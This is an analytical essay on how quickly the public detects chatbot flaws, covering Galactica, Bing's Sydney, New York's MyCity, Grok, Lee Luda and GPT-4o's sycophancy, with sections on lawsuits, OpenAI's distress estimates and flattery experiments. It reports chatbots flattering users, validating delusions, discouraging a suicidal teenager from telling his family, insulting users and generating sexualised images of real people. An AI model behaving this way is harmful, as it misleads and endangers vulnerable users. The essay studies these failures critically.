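Fear of embarrassment can also make a company less willing to look for flaws. The same practitioners named bad publicity, legal worries and the pursuit of profit as obstacles to inviting users to test their systems. Fear of embarrassment can lead to poor fixes as well. Platformer argued that Google created a public relations problem by editing people's requests, which it had done partly to avoid a different one.

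OpenAI and Google could act quickly because each had a working earlier state to return to. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in a comment reported by The Decoder that a developer cannot simply switch off flattery that training has built into a model's weights. Without an older model, OpenAI would have had to rely on its edited system prompt until it had trained a replacement. Google could go back to offering a chatbot that did not generate images of people, as it had until 1 February. Tay had no earlier version, but Microsoft could shut it down because it was less than a day old and nobody depended on it.

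Google also benefited from being able to disable a single feature. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine, its underlying models and its other products, and within the app Google had to disable only pictures of people. OpenAI had no single feature to disable, because flattery could appear in any conversation. Acting did little harm to any of the three companies, at least compared with another week of the same headlines.

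Twitter's cropping program was harder to give up, because every preview had to fit a picture into the available space. The company eventually changed the previews to show pictures in standard proportions. Portrait AI's developer had no earlier version without the flaw to return to, because the app's only purpose was to redraw faces and its model had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans. The developer apologised to people of colour in the app's description and promised to fix the problem "soon", but had not done so when Li and colleagues wrote about it.

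## Do other chatbot releases fit this explanation?

The six features that helped people catch the flaws in Tay, Gemini and GPT-4o come from studying those same cases, so only other releases can test them. Meta's Galactica in 2022 and the antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok in July 2025 both fit well. In the other cases below, somebody noticed a flaw long before anyone removed it, or users noticed one flaw and could not see another.

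| Case | When examples became public | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda's offensive replies | Early January 2021 | Withdrew the chatbot that month |
| Galactica's false answers | Within hours of release on 15 November 2022 | Withdrew the demo on 17 November |
| Bing's hostile replies | 23 November 2022 on a Microsoft forum; February 2023 on Reddit and in the press | Limited chats in February 2023 |
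| New York City's unlawful advice | Late March 2024 | Added warnings within days; withdrew the chatbot by 4 February 2026 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | Paused Grok's replies the same day |
| Grok's sexualised image edits | May 2025; a trend by late December | Restricted them on 9 and 14 January 2026 |

### Two quick withdrawals

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Scientists were sharing its false and biased results within hours, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted on Slashdot as *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, after about two days, although people usually say it lasted three.

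Some of Galactica's errors were easy to prove. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes citations that credited real researchers with papers that do not exist, which anybody could check with a quick search. Few readers would believe Galactica's history of bears in space, but it wrote just as fluently about proteins, where errors took more knowledge to spot. Meta had aimed the demo at people with that kind of knowledge, which helped. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and posted a series of convincing but wrong answers. A flaw therefore does not have to be obvious to everyone, as long as enough users can recognise it.

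Meta had measured part of the problem before it released Galactica. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the largest version of the model got 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law, compared with 21% for Meta's earlier model OPT. Meta's researchers acknowledged that Galactica's score was still low, and they listed a way of verifying its answers as future work. Meta launched the model despite this poor result on a test for falsehood, whereas OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025.

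Ross Taylor, who worked on the model, later explained the decision in a comment that Willison (2023) quoted. He said the eight-person team was overstretched and had released a base model (one without post-training) "without checks". The team wanted to learn what scientists would ask and relied on four disclaimers about made-up answers.

Thirteen days after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT also made things up, and users soon noticed, but it stayed online. This was probably because people found plenty of uses for ChatGPT that did not depend on accuracy, whereas Meta had advertised Galactica for its scientific knowledge, so falsehoods made it unsuitable for its main purpose. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could do. She also said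 that Galactica made things up less than other models did. If she was right, the amount of fabrication cannot explain why only Meta withdrew its model. Warnings cannot explain it either, since both companies had published some. The six features can explain how quickly people find a flaw, but not whether the company will withdraw the product.

The Grok case fits this explanation with fewer qualifications. Grok has an account on X that answers users in public, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a change it had made at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the change accidentally brought back outdated instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. The change was live for 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay. Anyone on X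 could read the posts, see what was wrong and share them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. xAI could also act fast because it could pause the account's replies and the fault was in code around the model, not in its weights.

As with Tay, the company's early explanation focused on users. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI described the faulty change only later. Catching one fault quickly also did not prevent the next. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Grok had denied the Holocaust and kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and published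 the prompt, but a different change caused a similar scandal two months later.

### A complaint on Microsoft's own forum

In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot for its Bing search engine began arguing with users. People posted screenshots on Reddit, including one in which the chatbot told a user who had challenged its facts that they had "not been a good user", according to The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023). A disturbing conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose then went viral. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* reports that Microsoft quickly limited how many exchanges a user could have with the chatbot. This was milder than a withdrawal because it left the model in place and gave people less time to lead it into strange conversations.

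About 12 weeks earlier, on 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had complained of similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that a chatbot named Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes Sydney as also writing, "I do not need or want your feedback."

Fortune (2023) could not confirm that Gupta's exchange was authentic, but noted that it resembled the later ones. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, based on earlier models that it had been testing in India since late 2020. Gupta had therefore found the behaviour in a predecessor of the version that caused the scandal, which still gave Microsoft a chance to look for it before the wider release. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* said executives could be forgiven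 for missing a few forum posts, but called it bewildering that Microsoft had not caught the more obvious flaws itself.

Gupta's post was as shocking as the screenshots from February, and it took no expertise to understand. But few people read it, and most of those who did probably could not try the chatbot themselves. This supports the most likely explanation for Gemini's three quiet weeks. No one has found an early complaint about Gemini's pictures that went unnoticed, but Gupta's post was such a complaint about Bing's predecessor, dated and published on a site that Microsoft ran.

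### New York accepted the flaw and kept the chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 and promised business owners "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. In late March 2024, about five months into the pilot, The Markup and THE CITY revealed that some of its advice would lead owners to break the law. The delay may be partly because people who ask a chatbot what the law requires usually don't know the answer, so they can't tell when it is wrong. Reporters could check the answers against the law, and once they published their findings, others could too.

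Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged within days that the chatbot had problems, but said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city kept it online and changed the warnings. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) found that the chatbot's page now called it "a beta product" and told people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, though the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour.

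The city later improved some of the answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, so it is unclear when, or whether, the unlawful advice stopped. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after Adams had acknowledged the problems, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made the decision, citing the chatbot's cost. StateScoop quotes him as saying that it was costing around half a million dollars, which he presented as an example of wasteful spending during a city budget gap.

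New York's case counts against part of the explanation. Like Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, the city faced embarrassing coverage and had something to go back to, a business website where it was already sending people to check the chatbot's answers. But Adams kept the chatbot running. He had said that people would come to New York to see what the city was doing, so switching the chatbot off would have meant admitting failure. Mamdani could end it without embarrassment because he had not launched it.

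### When users want the flawed output

Grok's sexualised pictures were at least as visible as its antisemitic posts. X users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. Such requests first surfaced in May 2025. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* notes that in July xAI released a new version of its image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. By late December the requests had become a trend. On 5 and 6 January 2026 users had Grok make an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 in a day. Some of the people pictured appeared to be children.

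| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for an explanation; X limits the Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation; X announces wider restrictions |

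The 9 January limit achieved little, because everyone could still make the same pictures with X's editing button or in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing* quotes the statement. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

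Journalists and campaigners were also pressing X, so the order of events does not prove that governments forced the change. Other evidence suggests that governments were the main reason. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the company added or promised safeguards. X also based part of its policy on local law. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, X said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures were illegal.

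The wider restrictions came two to three weeks after the trend took off and eight months after the first known cases. They were incomplete, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026. Yet xAI had stopped the antisemitic posts on the same public platform in less than a day. The most likely reason for the slower response is that users were getting the pictures they wanted, and the people harmed were often not using Grok. Musk was already joking about a picture of a toaster in a bikini on 2 January. Detection time can therefore be long even when many people have seen the evidence.

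### Two flaws in Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda allows a closer comparison because it had both a visible flaw and a hidden one. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. In early January 2021 users complained about racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot that month.

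The hidden flaw was in the training data. Scatter Lab developed Lee Luda using people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, which two of its other apps, Science of Love and Text At, had analysed. A Yonhap report in the AI Incident Database puts the total at 9.4 billion conversations from about 600,000 people. That would be almost 16,000 each, so the figure is probably for single messages. Verdict reports that the data covered 200,000 children under 14, and that training data containing names was later uploaded to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

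Scatter Lab had publicly promoted one of the apps as having gathered 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations to power its AI, according to The Korea Times (2021). But it had told the app's users only that it would use their data, and they did not realise it was using their messages to develop AI services. It had never asked for consent from the people those users were writing to.

People who received Lee Luda's offensive replies brought them to light. It is unclear who first publicly connected the chatbot with the private messages, but Lee Luda was already in the news by then. Press coverage led South Korea's privacy regulator to open an investigation on 12 January. The next day, four civic groups demanded a thorough inquiry into the use of personal data, according to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. After about 100 days of establishing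 the facts, the regulator found eight violations on 28 April and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. A class action over the same data took much longer. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment that is under appeal.

A single reply could show that Lee Luda was offensive, but establishing where Scatter Lab had got its data and what users had agreed to required access to the company's records. The messages in question dated back to February 2020, almost a year before the investigation. If the chatbot had been polite, the regulator might never have investigated. Scatter Lab ended the offensive replies immediately by withdrawing the chatbot, but it could not undo its use of the messages or recall the copies that people had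 downloaded from GitHub.

### The cases nobody caught

The main objection is that these cases are known only because somebody caught the flaw. A list of scandals makes the public look good at finding flaws, just as a list of solved crimes makes the police look good at solving them. It cannot show how many flaws nobody found, or how many of those had the same six features.

For a fair sample, researchers would choose releases without knowing what happened next, such as every update to five popular chatbots over a year. Testers would check each release for the same set of flaws. For each flaw found, researchers would record when the release containing it came out, when users first complained, when the developer acknowledged the flaw and when users stopped encountering it. Flaws that nobody else had noticed by the end of the study would stay in the sample.

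Those unnoticed flaws could change the result greatly. Suppose testers found ten flaws, and the public caught four of them, after 1, 2, 4 and 20 days, but had still not caught the other six after a year. The median detection time would be three days for the four caught flaws but more than a year for all ten. This sample would still be somewhat too favourable, because it would omit any flaws that the testers could not detect.

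Incident databases are much larger than any list of famous cases, but they have the same problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news reports. Before an incident is included, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be judged to fall within its scope.

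Losses at these six stages compound. Suppose a scandal has a 90% chance of getting through each stage and a slow, diffuse harm has a 30% chance. About 53% of the scandals would reach the database, but only about 0.07% of the diffuse harms (0.9^6 and 0.3^6). As an example of an incident very likely to be included, Mengesha and colleagues describe an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement. Tay, Gemini and the GPT-4o update closely match that description.

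Neither database is designed to measure detection time. They group news articles by incident, which helps to show when something became news but not when the developer released the flawed version or accepted that it was flawed. Even the news dates are not fully reliable. The OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count a later article about an old event as a new incident. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some incidents the AI Incident Database logged between August and October 2025 had surfaced late, while others had waited to be processed.

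Counting incidents does not solve the problem either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Raaj, 2026) points out that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use a system and how often they report its failures. Self-driving cars are an exception because their operators must report incidents, which researchers can compare with the distance driven. The equivalent for chatbots would be mandatory reports of flaws, compared with the number of conversations.

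Companies have better records than the public, but *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found a lack of incident reports from AI developers. One reason may be that people suing a company could obtain its written records of harm, according to a commentary on the AI Incident Database's website. The commentary says many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports without describing them as harm. Those files could show when users first complained about a flaw. AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so the public mostly doesn't learn about flaws that staff catch before anyone is harmed. New laws will not fill this gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU requires reports of some serious incidents and California requires reports of some catastrophic ones, but neither requires the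 authorities to publish them.

One recent study, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), does give detection times. It covers 36 failures of AI systems, drawn from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press.

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an outage | 4 | 2 hours |
| Connection to other software or data | 10 | 2 days |
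| Safety or legal compliance | 13 | 3 days |
| Unannounced change in a model's behaviour | 4 | 5 days |
| Faulty tests or measurements | 5 | 30 days |

The order is plausible, since an outage sets off alarms and a faulty test does not. But the groups are tiny, and incidents that reach court files tend to be severe. Bajaj estimated the times herself, and the engineer who reviewed 20 of her incidents checked only the type of failure. Her figures also conflict with her definitions. She classifies 19 of the 36 failures as "silent", meaning that people found them weeks or months later, so the median for all 36 would have to be at least weeks, but she gives it as three days. The study is a useful collection of cases, but its times are too unreliable to test the explanation.

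Comparisons within a single company or product, such as the one between Lee Luda's two flaws, are better evidence for now because they hold more circumstances constant. But they too include only flaws that were eventually discovered, so they cannot show how many never are. Developers' accounts of flaws that the public was slow to catch, such as the faults in Claude and a model's habit of using words for creatures, help correct that bias.

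## Why did milder flattery survive the rollback?

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it restored a version from late March that was also too flattering. Hundreds of millions of people used the restored version every day, and there was no second outcry. Over the following months, though, journalists and lawyers found people who had become delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT.

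### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn update HH and the March version GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company decided on Sunday 27 April to go back to GG. It could have gone back further, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also names the March version, but it summarises the same investigation. OpenAI publicly described the restored version only as an earlier one with more balanced behaviour, and nobody seems to have named a different version.

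The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew that HH was not the only problem. That Sunday he blamed the "last couple of" updates for the flattery, and GG was one of them.

A rollback removes only what changed between two versions. For example, 10% of a chatbot's answers might be flattering in January, 20% after an update in March and 50% after another in April. Undoing the April update would bring the share down to 20%, still twice the January level. But users who had just spent a weekend with the April version would notice the improvement, and few would remember how the chatbot answered in January.

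Rolling back to an even earlier version might not have been enough either. Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails about ChatGPT in March, and GG came out only late that month, so an older version probably prompted some of them. A GPT-4o version from November 2024, used in an experiment described below, told people they were in the right when almost everyone else thought they were in the wrong. OpenAI may have had no version of GPT-4o without the flaw. Georgetown Law cites the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

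OpenAI corrected HH much faster than GG. It took about three days to accept that HH was flawed and two more to remove it. It accepted GG's flaw after about a month, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for more than three months after that, until the much less sycophantic GPT-5 replaced it in August.

### People in crisis

The people who emailed Altman in March wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. They were not complaining about it. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that they alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before.

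Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

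Other people came to believe extraordinary things. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It told a recruiter in Toronto that a formula from their conversations would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), these suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026, a San Francisco court decided to coordinate 12 cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*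 (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In a separate federal suit over two deaths, the judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

State governments have sued OpenAI too, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states following on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

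The families' cases were still unresolved on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits that day and described a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Even a careful maker can be liable for harm caused by a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which that rule would not apply.

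Not all of these suits are about GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 became the default. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he wrote about killing himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness. These are one side's claims, but if they are true, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

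### What OpenAI's estimate means

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for example through delusions, and mania is a state of extreme energy and elation that can lead to reckless behaviour. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 560,000 people.

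OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits* gives the same share for users who may be discussing suicide. The three shares add up to 0.37%, or about 2.96 million people, which is probably where The Decoder got its figure of three million a week. That figure would be too high if some people belong to more than one group.

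The estimate is based on signs in what people typed, without any diagnosis. When something is this rare, a small error rate can greatly distort the result. Suppose 0.03% of users have symptoms and the screening finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. The total would be 0.07%, and more than half of the people flagged would not have symptoms.

Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. But being prone to delusions is different from showing signs of a delusion in a given week, so OpenAI's figure and the one from the studies could both be right.

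OpenAI made the estimate after GPT-5 had become the default, so it also provides little information about GG. A similar count from May or June 2025 would have been much more useful, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### What would show that ChatGPT caused the harm?

Neither the cases nor the estimate can show how much harm ChatGPT caused, because with so many users, some will have a crisis while using it by coincidence. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, about 100,000 of those users would have had one within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. Many of them would have talked with it about their delusions, and reporters could easily have found 50 who did.

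The cases are still important evidence because the transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote. Discouraging a suicidal teenager from telling his family is a serious failure whether or not a better answer would have saved him. Weeks of agreement could also plausibly strengthen a delusion. But the transcripts cannot show how many people would have stayed well with a franker chatbot.

A different problem with the 0.07% estimate is that there is nothing to compare it with. It could mean that ChatGPT makes people ill, that ill people are drawn to ChatGPT, or that its users are about as likely to be ill as everyone else.

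The best comparison would be between two large groups of users randomly assigned different versions. OpenAI had such groups in April 2025, because it had run an A/B test of HH. It could go back to those conversations and count the signs of distress in each group. If the normal rate is 0.07%, a test would need about 570,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth, to 0.084%. (A standard approximation for the size of each group is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the normal rate and *d* is the difference to be detected.) Each group would be only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users at the time.

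Such a comparison could miss a slow harm, because the A/B test may have been too short for one to develop. A flattering model might also encourage people to reveal more, so signs of distress could become more common in the text even if no more people were ill. Researchers could check this by also following users' health, with their consent, but that would be slower and much more expensive.

The closest thing to this is a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode made no difference to people's wellbeing, but those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

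That result is worrying but hard to interpret, since lonely or unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more. The study also took place months before GG. It was far too small to measure psychosis, because at a rate of 0.07% the researchers would expect fewer than one case among 981 people.

### Experiments on liking flattery

There is better evidence about why users tolerated the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

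In an example from The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. This answer is wrong, but it is polite and sounds reasonable, so a screenshot of it was unlikely to go viral.

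The version that gave such answers dates from November 2024, according to the same study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Even the least sycophantic of the 11 models took the user's side much more often than people did. Someone who suspected ChatGPT of flattery and asked another chatbot for a second opinion could easily have got the same flattery.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally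 unacceptable.

The table shows how much a flattering answer changed people's ratings, compared with a disapproving one. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
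| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants therefore preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Some also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

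In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Participants rated the advice more highly when told a person wrote it, but flattery changed their view of the conflict about equally in both groups. A label reminding users that they are talking to an AI would therefore probably not protect them from this effect.

These experiments had no neutral adviser, an important weakness that the researchers acknowledge. In the live chat, the alternative to a flattering chatbot was one that disapproved of whatever the participant had done, even though the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and the participant may have done nothing wrong. Some of the preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of unfair criticism. The researchers had found that people often read neutral answers as agreement, but a balanced adviser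 would still have been a fairer comparison.

The experiments were also short and measured what people said they would do, so they can't show whether people tire of flattery after a month or whether participants ever apologised. But they closely resemble how developers collect ratings. A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but a large A/B test would easily detect it and favour the flattering version.

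People who mocked HH's screenshots had no stake in the plans ChatGPT was praising, which helped them judge the praise. HH's best-known answers were also absurd. Participants in the first two experiments had no real stake either, although they were trying to imagine one, and they still preferred the flattering answers. So having no stake may not be enough if the flattery is mild.

### Why there was no second outcry

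In the simple model of public reports, the number of posts depends on how many users recognise a flaw. Few users recognised GG's flattery. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the flattering adviser "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, participants in the live chat mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot flattered them as when it did not.

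People are even less likely to recognize flattery in the most serious cases. A man who has come to believe his formula will break the internet thinks ChatGPT has helped him make a discovery. If he writes to OpenAI, it will be to share that discovery, much as people did in March, when the company received messages that looked like fan mail but were a warning.

This kind of harm also builds up gradually. The Times reports that the effects lasted only hours for the luckiest people and weeks or months for others, some of whom came back for many hours every day. A single answer may not alarm the person reading it, especially when it differs only slightly from the previous day's. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

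Tay's insults appeared in public, and HH's users published their own conversations because they found them funny. But someone confiding in a chatbot about suicide has no reason to post the conversation, so nobody else sees it. Habib's father told Focal News that the family had never worried about ChatGPT. The family's lawsuit quotes conversations they learned about only after Habib's death.

OpenAI had access to the conversations, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It should have known of this danger. As early as 2020, its staff had discussed people who became dependent on Replika, a companion chatbot app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times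 that some of the harm to users was "foreseen". She had tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

Instead, the alarm was raised by families, journalists and lawyers, who could read whole conversations after something had gone wrong. This took months and happened only if someone noticed a change in the user or the user died.

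### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Outside tests suggest it was safer. In October, the campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, where many of the worst cases had occurred. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it still had trouble with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

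Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and within days of the protests it let paying users switch back. This was the reverse of what had happened in April, since the public was now demanding the return of a model that OpenAI had already found too flattering.

In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. The Decoder links the warmer tone to complaints from users who missed GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. People who kept using it until then were flattered for almost ten months after Altman first admitted the problem.

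### Should adults be able to choose a flattering chatbot?

The users who protested the replacement of GPT-4o had a serious argument. Most of them were adults who had used it for months, tried its replacement and found it worse for their purposes. Their judgment was much better evidence of what they wanted than a thumbs-up on one answer. OpenAI's estimate implies that about one weekly user in 1,400 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rest could reasonably ask why they should lose something they valued, and some of them may have had few other sources of encouragement.

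OpenAI's staff had the same debate about Replika. Some thought letting the app use OpenAI's technology was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. Nobody has to accept frank advice from a friend, and many people choose friends who seldom give it. A developer that overrides what users say they want for their own good is claiming a lot of authority over their private lives.

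The main problem with this argument is that people can't easily choose flattery knowingly. Someone who picks a cheerful friend knows what they are getting, but participants in the experiments thought the flattering adviser was being fair. A person who mistakes praise for an independent opinion may quit a job or refuse to apologise because of it. This can also harm other people, such as the friend who never gets the apology. The argument also does not cover children, or adults who are already losing touch with reality.

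A developer could try to keep the warmth and drop the flattery. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers separately from their content. The content significantly changed how right people thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human tone did not. So a friendly chatbot that disagrees with people when they are wrong should do much less harm than GPT-4o did. It is less certain that users would like it as much, because the warm tone did not make participants significantly more likely to return either. But they had read only one answer, and people who have talked with a chatbot every day for a year may care much more about its manner.

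User choice is therefore a reasonable defence of OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to bring back GPT-4o for paying users who asked for it, though the company should also have told them plainly that the model was prone to flattery. It is a poor defence of the April rollback, which gave GG to everyone who opened ChatGPT, including teenagers. The only public sign that GG shared the flaw was Altman's remark about the "last couple of" updates.

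## Why are small or gradual declines slow to be caught?

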